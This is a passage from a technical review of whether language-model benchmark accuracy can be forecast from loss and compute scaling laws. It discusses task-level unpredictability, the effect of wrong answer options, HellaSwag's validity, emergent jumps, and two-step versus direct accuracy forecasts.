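| OpenBookQA | 16.8% (96.2%) | 8.4% (7.6%) | 1.9% (6.8%) |
| 17-task average | 0.14% (0.4%) | 0.05% (10.6%) | 2.9% (15.8%) |

If a model gets 35% of HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% would have been either 63% or 7%, neither of which would be useful to a developer.

The figures in brackets are odd because adding a larger model to the fit should improve the forecasts. It did improve the forecast of the average on all three corpora, but it made 8 of the 12 single-task forecasts worse. With three free constants and only six data points, a single point can change the fitted curve a lot. The smallest models are probably near chance on HellaSwag, which would leave even fewer points for estimating the slope.

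Averaging makes error easier to predict in two ways. If the error on each task deviates from its curve by about 8 points and the deviations are independent, the average over 17 tasks deviates by only 8/√17, or about 2 points. Deviations that tasks share, such as those from one badly tuned model, do not cancel. Averaging can also combine sudden improvements on different tasks into a gradual one. Suppose models fail each of ten tasks completely until their loss falls to that task's threshold, and then solve it completely. If the thresholds are 0.1 nats apart, the average error falls by 10 points for each 0.1-nat drop in loss, and a forecaster can extend that line. Nobody could forecast the improvement on any one task from models that had not yet reached its threshold. Even the forecast of the average would fail if no thresholds remained.

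Later work has also found average scores easier to use than single-task scores. Qin and colleagues found that accuracy averaged over five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, followed a single curve against validation bits per byte. On benchmarks where their models scored near chance, such as GSM8K, they used the answer loss instead. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which used models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, single-task accuracies varied considerably between checkpoints, especially for the small models. Plots of benchmark results against batch size (the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates) did not always show a clear optimum. When they did, the optimum was close to the batch size with the lowest validation loss.

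### The 39% result

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same models and looked at all 46 tasks one at a time. They plotted each task's score against validation loss, fitted the exponential curve, and sorted the tasks into six patterns:

| Pattern | As loss falls, the score |
|---|---|
| Predictable | rises and stays close to the trend |
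| Noisy | rises but varies widely around the trend |
| Trendless | stays flat, or varies too much to show a trend |
| Non-monotonic | switches between rising and falling |
| Inverse | falls |
| Breakthrough | stays flat, jumps, then levels off |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. Gadre and colleagues had seen similar variety in their plots. ARC-Easy followed the exponential curve, a task about computer science algorithms improved in a single step, and MathQA, a set of math word problems, stayed around chance.

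The six patterns raise different problems for a forecaster. On a noisy task the trend is real, and a bigger test or more models would make it clearer. On a flat task, a forecaster can't tell whether or when scores will start to improve. Non-monotonic and breakthrough tasks are worse, because a curve that fits the small models well can give wrong predictions for the large ones. The next section discusses why accuracy behaves like this when loss does not.

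The 39% is a rough figure. Lourie, Hu and Cho defined the patterns informally and sorted the tasks by judgement, reasoning that researchers would disagree about formal criteria too. Some of the tasks are also very small. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points on the two tasks with 32 questions and about 6 points on the two with 60, so even a perfectly regular improvement could look noisy or trendless. Wrong answer keys can also obscure an improvement, because a better model can get a lower score. The version of LLM-Foundry that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some experiments had wrong labels for SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, so Lourie, Hu and Cho disregarded it.

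Almost all of the 104 models have fewer than half a billion parameters, so scores on a hard exam are unlikely to show a trend. The 39% figure therefore applies to these tasks at these model sizes, and would probably change with different tasks or sizes.

None of this makes single tasks easier to forecast from small models. One alternative, proposed in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), is to replace the fixed curve with a neural network, on the grounds that average validation loss is not enough to predict every task. The network predicts a model's later scores from the model's earlier scores and the probabilities the model assigned to individual tokens of validation text.

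### Changing the validation text or the test setup

A loss-to-accuracy curve also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, and measured their losses on both C4 text and code in 100 programming languages.

On HellaSwag, the C4-trained and RedPajama-trained models fell on the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on code, the C4-trained models appeared much better, with higher scores even at a worse loss. This is probably because C4 is filtered for English and contains little code, so models trained on it are bad at predicting code. That hardly matters on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the ending of a short English passage. A RedPajama-trained model can have the same loss on code while being much weaker at English.

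On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, RedPajama looked like the better training corpus when the loss was measured on C4 text, but C4 looked better when the loss was measured on code. Both plots used the same models and CoQA scores.

The constants that Gadre and colleagues fitted show a similar problem. At a loss of 2.5 on C4 text, the curve for C4-trained models gives an average error of 53.6%, and the curve for RedPajama-trained models gives 48.7%. In the forecasts for 6.9 billion parameters, the C4-trained model's loss is 0.17 nats lower, but its error is not lower. Gadre and colleagues also concluded that each training corpus needs its own curve and that comparing corpora by a single validation loss can mislead.

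The choice of validation text also affects how predictable the loss is. For C4-trained models, forecasts of the loss on code often had large errors, but forecasts for a German version of C4 were never off by more than 7.6%, although C4 should contain little German.

Details of the test can change the pattern too. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the models from Gadre and colleagues with 200 checkpoints that Magnusson and colleagues had released in 2025, from models of 20 million to a billion parameters. Ten tasks appeared in both projects, but the prompts, the number of solved examples and sometimes the number of answer options differed, as did the models' architectures. Using C4 loss for both, they found that:

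- CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was non-monotonic in the first project and followed a clean curve in the second.
- MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise were very different.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had a trend in the first project and none in the second, because the second set of models covered too narrow a range of losses.

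The BoolQ result is the least worrying, because including a wider range of models fixes it. The CommonsenseQA result is harder to dismiss. Gadre and colleagues used a version with fewer answer options, but so much else differed that we can't tell which differences mattered.

### Whether the two papers conflict

The two papers' findings are mostly compatible, although their titles contradict each other. Gadre and colleagues forecast an average, reported that single tasks were much harder to predict, and left them to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined single tasks and did not test forecasts of the average. The average followed a smooth curve even though many of the tasks in it did not. Its 17 tasks include CommonsenseQA, which was non-monotonic, and the algorithms task, which improved in a step.

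The 39% reported by Lourie, Hu and Cho is the share of tasks whose scores followed a regular trend across the available models, including large ones. It is not a success rate for forecasting a large model's score from small models, which is harder. ARC-Easy follows the exponential curve, yet the forecasts for it were off by as much as 29%.

The selection of tasks matters more to what Gadre and colleagues can claim. Their rule is fair in that it uses only small models, so a forecaster could apply it before training the large one. But it removes the tasks on which small models score near chance, where a forecast would be most informative. The result therefore covers only how much better a larger model will do, on average, on tasks that small models can already do to some extent, and a developer can't use it to predict when a model will start to do well on MMLU.

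Gadre and colleagues checked whether selecting these 17 tasks had made their forecasts look better than they were. With all 46 tasks in the average, the forecast error for the 6.9-billion-parameter runs was still under 3%. It stayed fairly stable even when a stricter rule removed 40 of the tasks, and rose sharply only when more were removed. So a good forecast did not require exactly these 17 tasks.

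The 46-task result is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because tasks that stay at chance are easy to forecast. If the 29 excluded tasks had not improved at all, the average error over all 46 would have fallen by only about 3 points between the largest model in the fit and the 6.9-billion-parameter one. A forecast of no change would then have missed by about 5%, compared with about 17% for the 17 selected tasks. Selecting tasks with signal therefore makes the test of the curve harder to pass, although it also narrows the claim.

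In 2026, Lourie, Cho and other colleagues took a more favourable view of loss in their work on small-scale experiments. They argue that a researcher who only wants a better model doesn't need to forecast its scores. They assume that equal loss means equal ability when the data is the same. If so, a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every ability with less compute, including abilities that nobody can predict. They checked the assumption on a few tasks, including ARC-Easy, and found that the scores followed a common trend. They too chose tasks on which small models show some signal, so the assumption remains untested on tasks where small models do no better than guessing.

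## How answer probabilities become accuracy, and what is lost

Accuracy and loss are both computed from a model's log-probabilities, yet only 18 of the 46 tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined followed a predictable trend as loss fell. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where this predictability is lost. They followed individual questions through the calculation that turns log-probabilities into accuracy, and measured how closely the score tracked training compute after each step.

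### From log-probability to right or wrong

The calculation begins with ln p(correct), the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer after reading the question. With the sign reversed, this is the answer loss on a single question. Three steps turn it into a mark:

1. Take the exponential. This gives p(correct), the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written next.
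2. Divide by the total probability of the listed options. This gives the correct answer's share, p(correct) ÷ Σ p(option).
3. Give a mark of 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 if another option does.

The Brier score also uses the shares from the second step.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran this calculation on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and both parts of ARC, for five families of models:

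| Family | Models compared |
|---|---|
| Pythia | Nine sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight checkpoints of the largest |
| Cerebras-GPT | Seven sizes from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter |
| OLMo | Seven checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, from 4 billion to 2.4 trillion tokens |
| INCITE | Six checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, from 240 billion to 1 trillion tokens |
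| LLM360 Amber | Thirteen checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, up to 1.26 trillion tokens |

For every question, they computed the correlation between compute and score across the models of a family. Loss normally falls as compute rises within a family, so correlations with loss should look much the same with the sign reversed. They then counted the questions with a correlation above 0.75. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the rank correlations came out as follows:

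| Score on one question | Share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | About 90% |
| Share among the listed options | About 40% |
| Brier score | About 40% |
| Right or wrong | Lower still |

Taking the exponential changes nothing here because it leaves the models in the same order. The large drop in correlation comes when the calculation includes the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the same analysis for ARC-Easy and HellaSwag and found a similar pattern. Across all the benchmarks, model families and summary statistics, the correlations weakened in this order in at least 82% of cases.

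The final drop, from shares to marks, occurs partly because a mark has only two values and can't closely follow many levels of compute. Suppose a family has eight models and only the smallest gets a question wrong. The mark never gets worse as compute grows, but its correlation with compute is only 0.58. This explanation doesn't apply to the drop from 90% to 40%, because shares vary continuously.

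Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations across whole model families and did not try to predict a large model's scores from those of small ones.

### The effect of the wrong options

The question about what Earth's core is mainly made of illustrates the problem. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the rest of each model's probability goes to answers not listed.

| | Small model | Larger model |
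|---|---|---|
| p(iron), correct | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| p(magma) | 0.015 | 0.140 |
| p(basalt) | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| p(quartz) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Answer loss | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Share of iron among the options | 50% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model is five times as likely to answer "iron", so its answer loss is much lower. But it is also nine times as likely to answer "magma", perhaps because it has learned to associate magma with the inside of the Earth. The mark changes from right to wrong, and the Brier score gets worse too. If a still larger model gave "iron" a probability of 0.50 and "magma" 0.10, the mark would change back to right. The answer loss would have fallen throughout, from 3.9 to 2.3 to 0.7.

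On a four-option question, the model is always right if the correct answer's share of the probability is above 50% and always wrong if it is below 25%. In between, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the other options. If the correct answer has 40%, the model is right when the wrong options get 20% each and wrong when one of them gets 50%.

In the real data, the wrong options usually became more probable along with the correct one as compute increased. This makes sense, since a better model is better at predicting what kind of answer fits. But at a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong options still varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question, but leave open whether such trends could be extrapolated.

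Small errors in estimating how answer probabilities change with compute can cause large errors in predicting when a model will answer correctly. Suppose a wrong option leads the correct answer by 0.6 nats, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.5 nats to the log-probability of the correct answer and 0.3 to that of the wrong one. The correct answer catches up after three tenfold increases. If the wrong option actually gains 0.4, catching up takes six, so an error of 0.1 in one slope changes the required compute by a factor of a thousand.

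Loss on ordinary text doesn't help with this, because at each position it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Raising that probability lowers the total for the tens of thousands of other tokens, but the loss is the same however that total is divided among them. Two models can therefore have equal losses on every document and still differ in whether they give "magma" a higher probability than "iron" on a particular question.

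A metric that compares the right token with wrong ones can still scale predictably. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) measures how often the correct next token is among a model's top few predictions, and finds that this frequency follows a power law in model size about as closely as loss does. But the metric averages over many token positions and compares the correct token with the entire vocabulary, whereas a benchmark question compares one answer with three wrong answers that somebody chose.

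Changing the wrong answer options can change which model scores higher. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested models on the same 30 correct answers with lists of 4 and 100 options. With 4 options and easy wrong answers, EXAONE-4.0-32B scored 99.8% and A.X-4.0 scored 97.7%. With 100 options, EXAONE fell to 71.4% and A.X to 95.1%. EXAONE may have fallen partly because it has difficulty with long lists, since its accuracy also depended on the correct answer's position in the list.

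### Why HellaSwag follows loss closely

The wrong options should cause less trouble on HellaSwag than on most benchmarks. A model gets an item right by giving a real continuation a higher probability than three false ones, and pretraining consists of raising the probability of real continuations. About two thirds of the items come from WikiHow, whose articles resemble much of the web text in a training corpus. The endings are also long enough that a score rarely depends on one word, unlike with "iron" and "magma".

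HellaSwag's wrong endings also share a weakness because an early language model wrote them. As a model gets better at predicting human writing, it should assign these endings less and less probability relative to the correct ones, across thousands of items at once. That may be why Du and colleagues found a stronger correlation with loss for HellaSwag than for MMLU.

Plots by Schaeffer and colleagues show that individual HellaSwag items still behave irregularly. They argue that shifts of probability between wrong options don't average out over a benchmark, because a shift matters only if it lets an option overtake the correct answer. Their argument is good for shifts that affect many questions in the same way, but unrelated flips partly cancel, evidently enough over 10,042 items to leave a smooth curve.

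HellaSwag's closeness to language modelling makes its scores harder to interpret. *What the HellaSwag? On the Validity of Common-Sense Reasoning Benchmarks* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether HellaSwag measures common sense by having ten models choose an ending without reading the passage. The models saw only the endings and, where the item supplied them, the first few words of the final sentence. On average, 68% of their choices stayed the same. Replacing the passage with "Lorem ipsum" filler gave similar results.

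The table shows five of the models, scored by log-probability. The accuracies are sums of the proportions that Chizhov and colleagues report. The last column is a calculation of how many choices would stay the same if being right with the passage were independent of being right without it and wrong choices were random.

| Model | Accuracy with passage | Accuracy without | Choices unchanged | Unchanged if unrelated |
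|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46% | 37% | 71% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% | 36% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 70% | 52% | 71% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 62% | 71% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% | 74% | 58% |

Guessing would get 25%, so the endings alone contain a good deal of information about the right answer. Memorised answers can't be the main explanation, because many of the unchanged choices were wrong. Pythia made the same wrong choice both times on 39% of all items, and the same right choice on 32%.

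The 68% figure is more informative for small models than for large ones. OLMo 2 32B would keep 58% of its choices even if the two sets of answers were unrelated, because it is often right both times. An unchanged choice also doesn't prove that the passage had no effect, since the passage might have made the model favor a correct answer more strongly. The passage clearly helps the stronger models, adding 22 points for both 32-billion-parameter models but only 9 for Pythia.

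Scores with and without the passage nevertheless rise almost together, with a correlation above 0.99 across all ten models. The wide range of model sizes inflates this figure, just as it inflates the correlation between scores and loss. Still, HellaSwag scores would rise smoothly as loss falls even without the passages. The close match between scores and loss is therefore good evidence that models with lower loss are better at recognising plausible text, but much weaker evidence that they are better at working out what happens next.

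Chizhov and colleagues also used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check the items for errors. It flagged an ungrammatical wrong ending in 39% of items, but an ungrammatical right ending in only 6%. In 21%, it rated another ending just as good as the official answer. These labels come from one model and may be wrong, but grammatical errors in the wrong endings would explain how models can do so well without the passage. The length of the endings also matters. Llama 3.2 1B got 72% right when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was, even though the scoring averaged over tokens.

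GoldenSwag is a proposed cleaned subset of HellaSwag with 1,525 of its items. Small models score lower on it than on HellaSwag and large models score higher, so its loss-to-accuracy curve would be steeper. Without the passage, small models score below chance on GoldenSwag. This is partly by design, because the filter removed every item that at least seven of the ten models tested could answer without the passage.

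Other multiple-choice tests can also reward a model for ruling out bad options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes measuring this by pooling the options from several questions, so that five questions with four options each share a list of 20. A model that knows the answers should keep its accuracy, but one that had picked the least implausible of four options may now prefer an option from another question. The paper calls this drop in accuracy the "elimination credit".

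### Are sudden jumps an artefact of the metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who later contributed to the work on wrong options, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities seem to appear suddenly in large models mainly because researchers score smooth improvements with all-or-nothing metrics.

Their model is simple. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with size, so that the probability of getting a token right, e^(−L), rises smoothly. If an answer has n tokens and the evaluator gives credit only when all of them are right, then

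accuracy ≈ (e^(−L))ⁿ = e^(−nL)

This calculation treats errors on different tokens as independent, which they aren't, but it gives roughly the right shape. For example, if loss per token halves from each of five models to the next, from 1.39 to 0.087, their accuracies on five-token answers are 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero and appear to lack the ability. The average number of wrong tokens per answer falls more evenly, from 3.75 to 2.5, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4.

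Multiple-choice accuracy can produce a jump in a different way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a threshold applied to a continuous score. The score is the correct option's lead over the strongest wrong option, in nats, and the threshold is zero. The size of the jump depends on how much the lead varies between questions. Suppose leads follow a bell curve and their average rises from −0.5 to 0.5. Accuracy then rises from 16% to 84% if their standard deviation is 0.5, but only from 40% to 60% if it is 2.

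Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As model size increased, accuracy jumped, but a measure of how many tokens were wrong improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps earlier researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

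The metric creates or exaggerates many jumps, but GPT-3's results for two-digit addition suggest that it doesn't account for all of them. Accuracy rose most steeply between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, from 11.9% to 55.5%. If every answer had three digits and the model above held, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of these figures, 49% and 82%, so most of the jump would remain. This correction is if anything too large, because many of the answers have only two digits and one token can hold several digits.

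Later work has found other jumps that survive:

- On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues found that the loss thresholds remained under two continuous metrics.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point, on additions longer than those they had trained on. The results fell into two clusters, and still did so under a continuous score, the highest loss on any one token. That score is severe, however, since one bad token determines it.
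- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to discontinuities in modular arithmetic and translation that a change of metric does not remove. It also objects to a test for jumps that divides the range of scores by the typical step between models and requires a result above 100. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5.

A smooth metric may be no easier to forecast. In the ARC-Challenge results, moving from the correct answer's share to the Brier score restored almost none of the correlation with compute. Both metrics are continuous, but they also depend on the probabilities given to the wrong options. In an earlier draft, Schaeffer and colleagues recommended that developers who want predictable scores use the probability of the correct answer before any comparison with the listed options, which amounts to using the answer loss. The drawback is that users often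 care whether the whole answer is right, as with a sum, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

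## Predicting single benchmarks from the loss on their correct answers

A developer who needs an accuracy forecast can still use the answer loss, because a fitted curve can convert it into accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues tried this on eight benchmarks separately, which is harder than forecasting the 17-task average that Gadre and colleagues used.

They forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. To do this, they trained 16 small models with the same architecture and mixture of text. These came in four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters), and each size was trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Together, the 16 runs took 3.2% of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.3% of that of the 13-billion one,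 and just under 1% of the two combined. The forecasts are a long extrapolation, since the largest of the small runs used about an eightieth of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model and a two-hundredth of that of the 13-billion one.

### The two steps

The first step applies the usual scaling law to the answer loss, measured in bits per byte:

answer loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Each benchmark gets its own five constants, fitted to the 16 small models at the end of their training. The second step converts the answer loss L into accuracy with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

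accuracy = f + h / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

- f is the accuracy at a very high loss, which should be close to chance.
- h is the total rise from that floor to the ceiling.
- L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway up, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

Because models of different sizes fell on the same curve, Bhagia and colleagues could also fit the second step to checkpoints from partway through training, about 1,400 points in all. They smoothed the points, dropped the first tenth of each run, and added an artificial point with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%. This last point constrains the fit on benchmarks where the small models have barely begun to improve.

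To make a forecast, they put the target's N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second. All scores are five-shot, and the evaluator scores the options as continuations.

| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual | Errors in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% | −0.6, −0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% | +1.2, +2.1 |
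| PIQA | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% | −0.8, −0.9 |
| SIQA | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% | −1.2, −1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% | +3.1, +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% | −5.2, −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% | −8.0, −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% | −10.4, −11.1 |

The mean absolute error is 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Predictions for the first four benchmarks are within about 2 points, and those for the other four are off by 6.9 points on average.

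The MMLU forecast is the most impressive. The best small model scored only about 35%, and the method correctly predicted a rise of about 14 points from there. It worked partly because the evaluator scored the answers as continuations instead of scoring the usual answer letters, so the small models improved early enough to fit a curve to their results. However, few people report this version of MMLU for strong models.

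ARC-Easy is the opposite case. The best small model already scored about 70%, and the 7-billion-parameter target scored 84.6%, but the forecast predicted less than half of that improvement.

### How an error in the loss becomes an error in accuracy

The damage from a wrong loss forecast depends on where the model sits on the curve. Take an invented benchmark with a floor of 25%, a rise of 75 points, k = 5 and L₀ = 0.9, and suppose the first step always overestimates the loss by 13%:

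| True loss | Forecast loss | Accuracy at true loss | Accuracy at forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.02 | 62.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The same relative error costs 11 points in the middle of the curve and less than 1 point near the top.

The second step can add an error of its own if the curve has the wrong shape at losses the small models never reached. Bhagia and colleagues checked this by putting the targets' true answer losses into the curve. Their published errors make it possible to split each miss in two, as here for the 7-billion-parameter model:

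| Benchmark | Actual accuracy | Curve with the true loss | Full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9% | 57.2% | 51.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 49.4% | 45.3% | 44.2% |
| SIQA | 59.9% | 62.7% | 58.7% |

On ARC-Easy, the curve alone made the prediction 3.8 points too low, and the overestimated loss lowered it by another 4.2 points. The scaling law had fitted the small models' ARC-Easy losses to within about 1%, so a close fit to small models evidently does little to guarantee an accurate prediction for a larger one.

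SIQA looks much better in the first table than here because two errors mostly cancelled. The curve was 2.8 points too high, and using the forecast loss lowered the result by 4.0 points. Errors must have partly cancelled for PIQA too, since the full forecast was also closer to the actual score than the curve with the true loss. So both steps clearly worked only for MMLU and HellaSwag.

### Noisy benchmarks and WinoGrande

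Bhagia and colleagues left WinoGrande out of the eight benchmarks but ran the method on it, with the smaller target model, in a separate analysis of noise. The full forecast was off by 8.9% of the true accuracy, while the curve was off by 23.7% when given the true loss. The full forecast was closer because its errors again partly cancelled out.

For that analysis, they measured how much the answer loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of the largest small run. It varied by 0.75% of its average on WinoGrande and by 0.09% on HellaSwag. Across ten benchmarks (the eight plus WinoGrande and BoolQ), this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step. That correlation depends largely on WinoGrande. Without WinoGrande, the correlation in the published figures is only about 0.3, which makes the variation less useful as a warning sign.

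The four benchmarks with the steadiest answer loss, relative to its average, are also the four with forecasts within about 2 points. A developer can measure this steadiness before paying for the large run. A noisy loss doesn't always lead to a poor forecast, though. BoolQ's loss was noisier than that of any of the eight, but its forecast was off by only 1.8%.

Forecasts were usually more accurate when the small models used more compute. When the small models together used 0.1% of the target model's compute instead of 3.2%, the MMLU error rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models improved the forecasts more than training the small ones for longer did. But forecasts for the two ARC benchmarks were slightly more accurate with less compute, which suggests that their errors were not due to a shortage of data points.

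### Replacing the answer loss

The first version of the paper, from December 2024, compares the answer loss with three alternatives. One uses the loss on C4 web text as the intermediate step. Another uses a loss that also depends on the wrong options. The last merges both formulas into one and fits accuracy directly to N and D. The table gives errors relative to the true accuracy, first for the 7-billion-parameter model and then for the 13-billion-parameter model.

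| Route to accuracy | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer loss | 1.3%, 0.7% | 1.4%, 2.5% | 9.4%, 11.4% | 5.9%, 6.1% |
| Loss on C4 text | 2.2%, 5.0% | 4.5%, 5.7% | 1.2%, 1.9% | 3.0%, 5.4% |
| Loss including wrong options | 18.3%, 20.2% | 7.2%, 10.5% | 5.4%, 6.2% | 8.2%, 7.9% |
| One merged formula | 5.6%, 7.1% | 0.5%, 0.8% | 6.1%, 7.9% | 6.8%, 7.1% |

The loss on ordinary web text gave better predictions on average than the loss on the benchmark's own answers, and it reduced the ARC-Easy error to between 1 and 2 points. Bhagia and colleagues kept the answer loss because it was better on MMLU, which they cared about most. That preference is reasonable, but they chose after seeing the errors on the targets, so the MMLU result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

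In this experiment, the average loss on general text left out very little of what matters for the benchmark. One likely reason is that the C4 text has far more tokens than a few thousand short answers, so its average is steadier. Another is that every model had the same architecture and mixture of training text, so models that improved on C4 also improved on science questions.

Including the wrong options in the loss did not improve the predictions, even though Schaeffer and colleagues traced much of the unpredictability of accuracy to those options. The combined loss was more closely linked to accuracy on some benchmarks, but the scaling law's extrapolations of it were off by 4% to 5% on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Because accuracy is so sensitive to the combined loss, predicting accuracy from it magnified the error.

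The results for the merged formula differ most between the two versions of the paper. The later version reports an average error of more than 30 points when the formula predicts accuracy directly from N and D. In the first version, the formula was only slightly worse than the two-step method and was more accurate on four of the eight benchmarks. The formula has seven constants to fit to 16 data points, and the fit can settle on a bad solution, as it did for CommonsenseQA. The large change between versions is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with this formula than with direct prediction in general.

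### Predicting accuracy from compute alone

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters should skip the loss. Their formula has only two constants for each benchmark:

−ln Q = A / C^α

C is training compute, and Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect score gets 1. The formula is a power law relating −ln Q to C, but accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute is S-shaped. Suppose α is 0.2 and a model scores 62.5% on a four-option benchmark, so that Q is 0.5. Each tenfold increase in compute then divides −ln Q by 1.58. In tenfold steps from a thousandth of that model's compute to a thousand times as much, the accuracies are 30%, 38%, 50%, 62.5%, 73%, 82% and 88%.

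Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. For the main test, they used 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. The average error was 1.2 points on WinoGrande, 1.9 on ARC-Easy, 3.0 on HellaSwag, and 2.0 over all twelve benchmarks. So WinoGrande can be predicted given enough runs well above chance, and here it was easier to forecast than HellaSwag.

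They also fitted two-step forecasts to the same runs:

| Method | Average error in points | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in compute | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Two steps, straight line from answer loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, sigmoid from answer loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The paper describes these as averages over all twelve benchmarks, but the power-law figures match the averages for just five of them: HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA and SciQ. The comparison therefore probably covers only those five.

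Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step sigmoid's poor forecasts to compounding, in which the second step amplifies the errors of the first. The ARC results of Bhagia and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, but their SIQA result shows that errors can also cancel. On average, the two-step sigmoid also fitted the small runs less well, with a typical error of 1.7 points against 1.1 for the power law. This poorer fit may explain part of its poor forecasting.

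The test was also much easier than Bhagia and colleagues' test. It extrapolated by a factor of 6.7, rather than 80 or 200, and it fixed the number of tokens per parameter, so compute determined both N and D. A second formula, −ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β, does not require a fixed ratio. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which were either larger or trained on 160 tokens per parameter. I would trust the direct method for a modest increase in compute, but nobody has shown that it beats the two-step method over a large one.

 

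The loss can be informative even when compute alone predicts scores well. When the recipe is fixed, compute determines the loss to within a small error, so a formula that uses one gains little from adding the other. Krajewski and colleagues also compared how closely different measures track ARC-Easy accuracy across their runs. The typical error was 1.1 points for the loss on C4 text and 1.0 for the log-probability of the correct answers. On a single mixture of text, the average loss again captured almost everything that the answer loss did. But every measure they compared improves steadily with compute, so all of them were bound to fit well.

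### Adding past scores and token-level losses

Averaging the loss over tokens still discards information. A model that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same average loss as one that gives them 0.25 and 1. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tests whether such differences help predict scores.

Its predictor is a neural network with about 20 million parameters, trained on data from 144 public training runs. Those runs covered 24 training corpora and six model sizes, from 90 million to a billion parameters. For a new run, the network takes the benchmark scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens of validation text. It then predicts the benchmark scores for the remaining 80%.

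Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid that converts average validation loss into accuracy. The sigmoid had an advantage because it used the true loss at each later checkpoint, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Two other versions of the network show where the improvement came from. One used past scores but no loss, and the other used past scores and the average probability of the validation tokens. The table gives average errors in points.

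| Task | Sigmoid from average loss | Past scores only | Past scores and average probability | Past scores and token probabilities |
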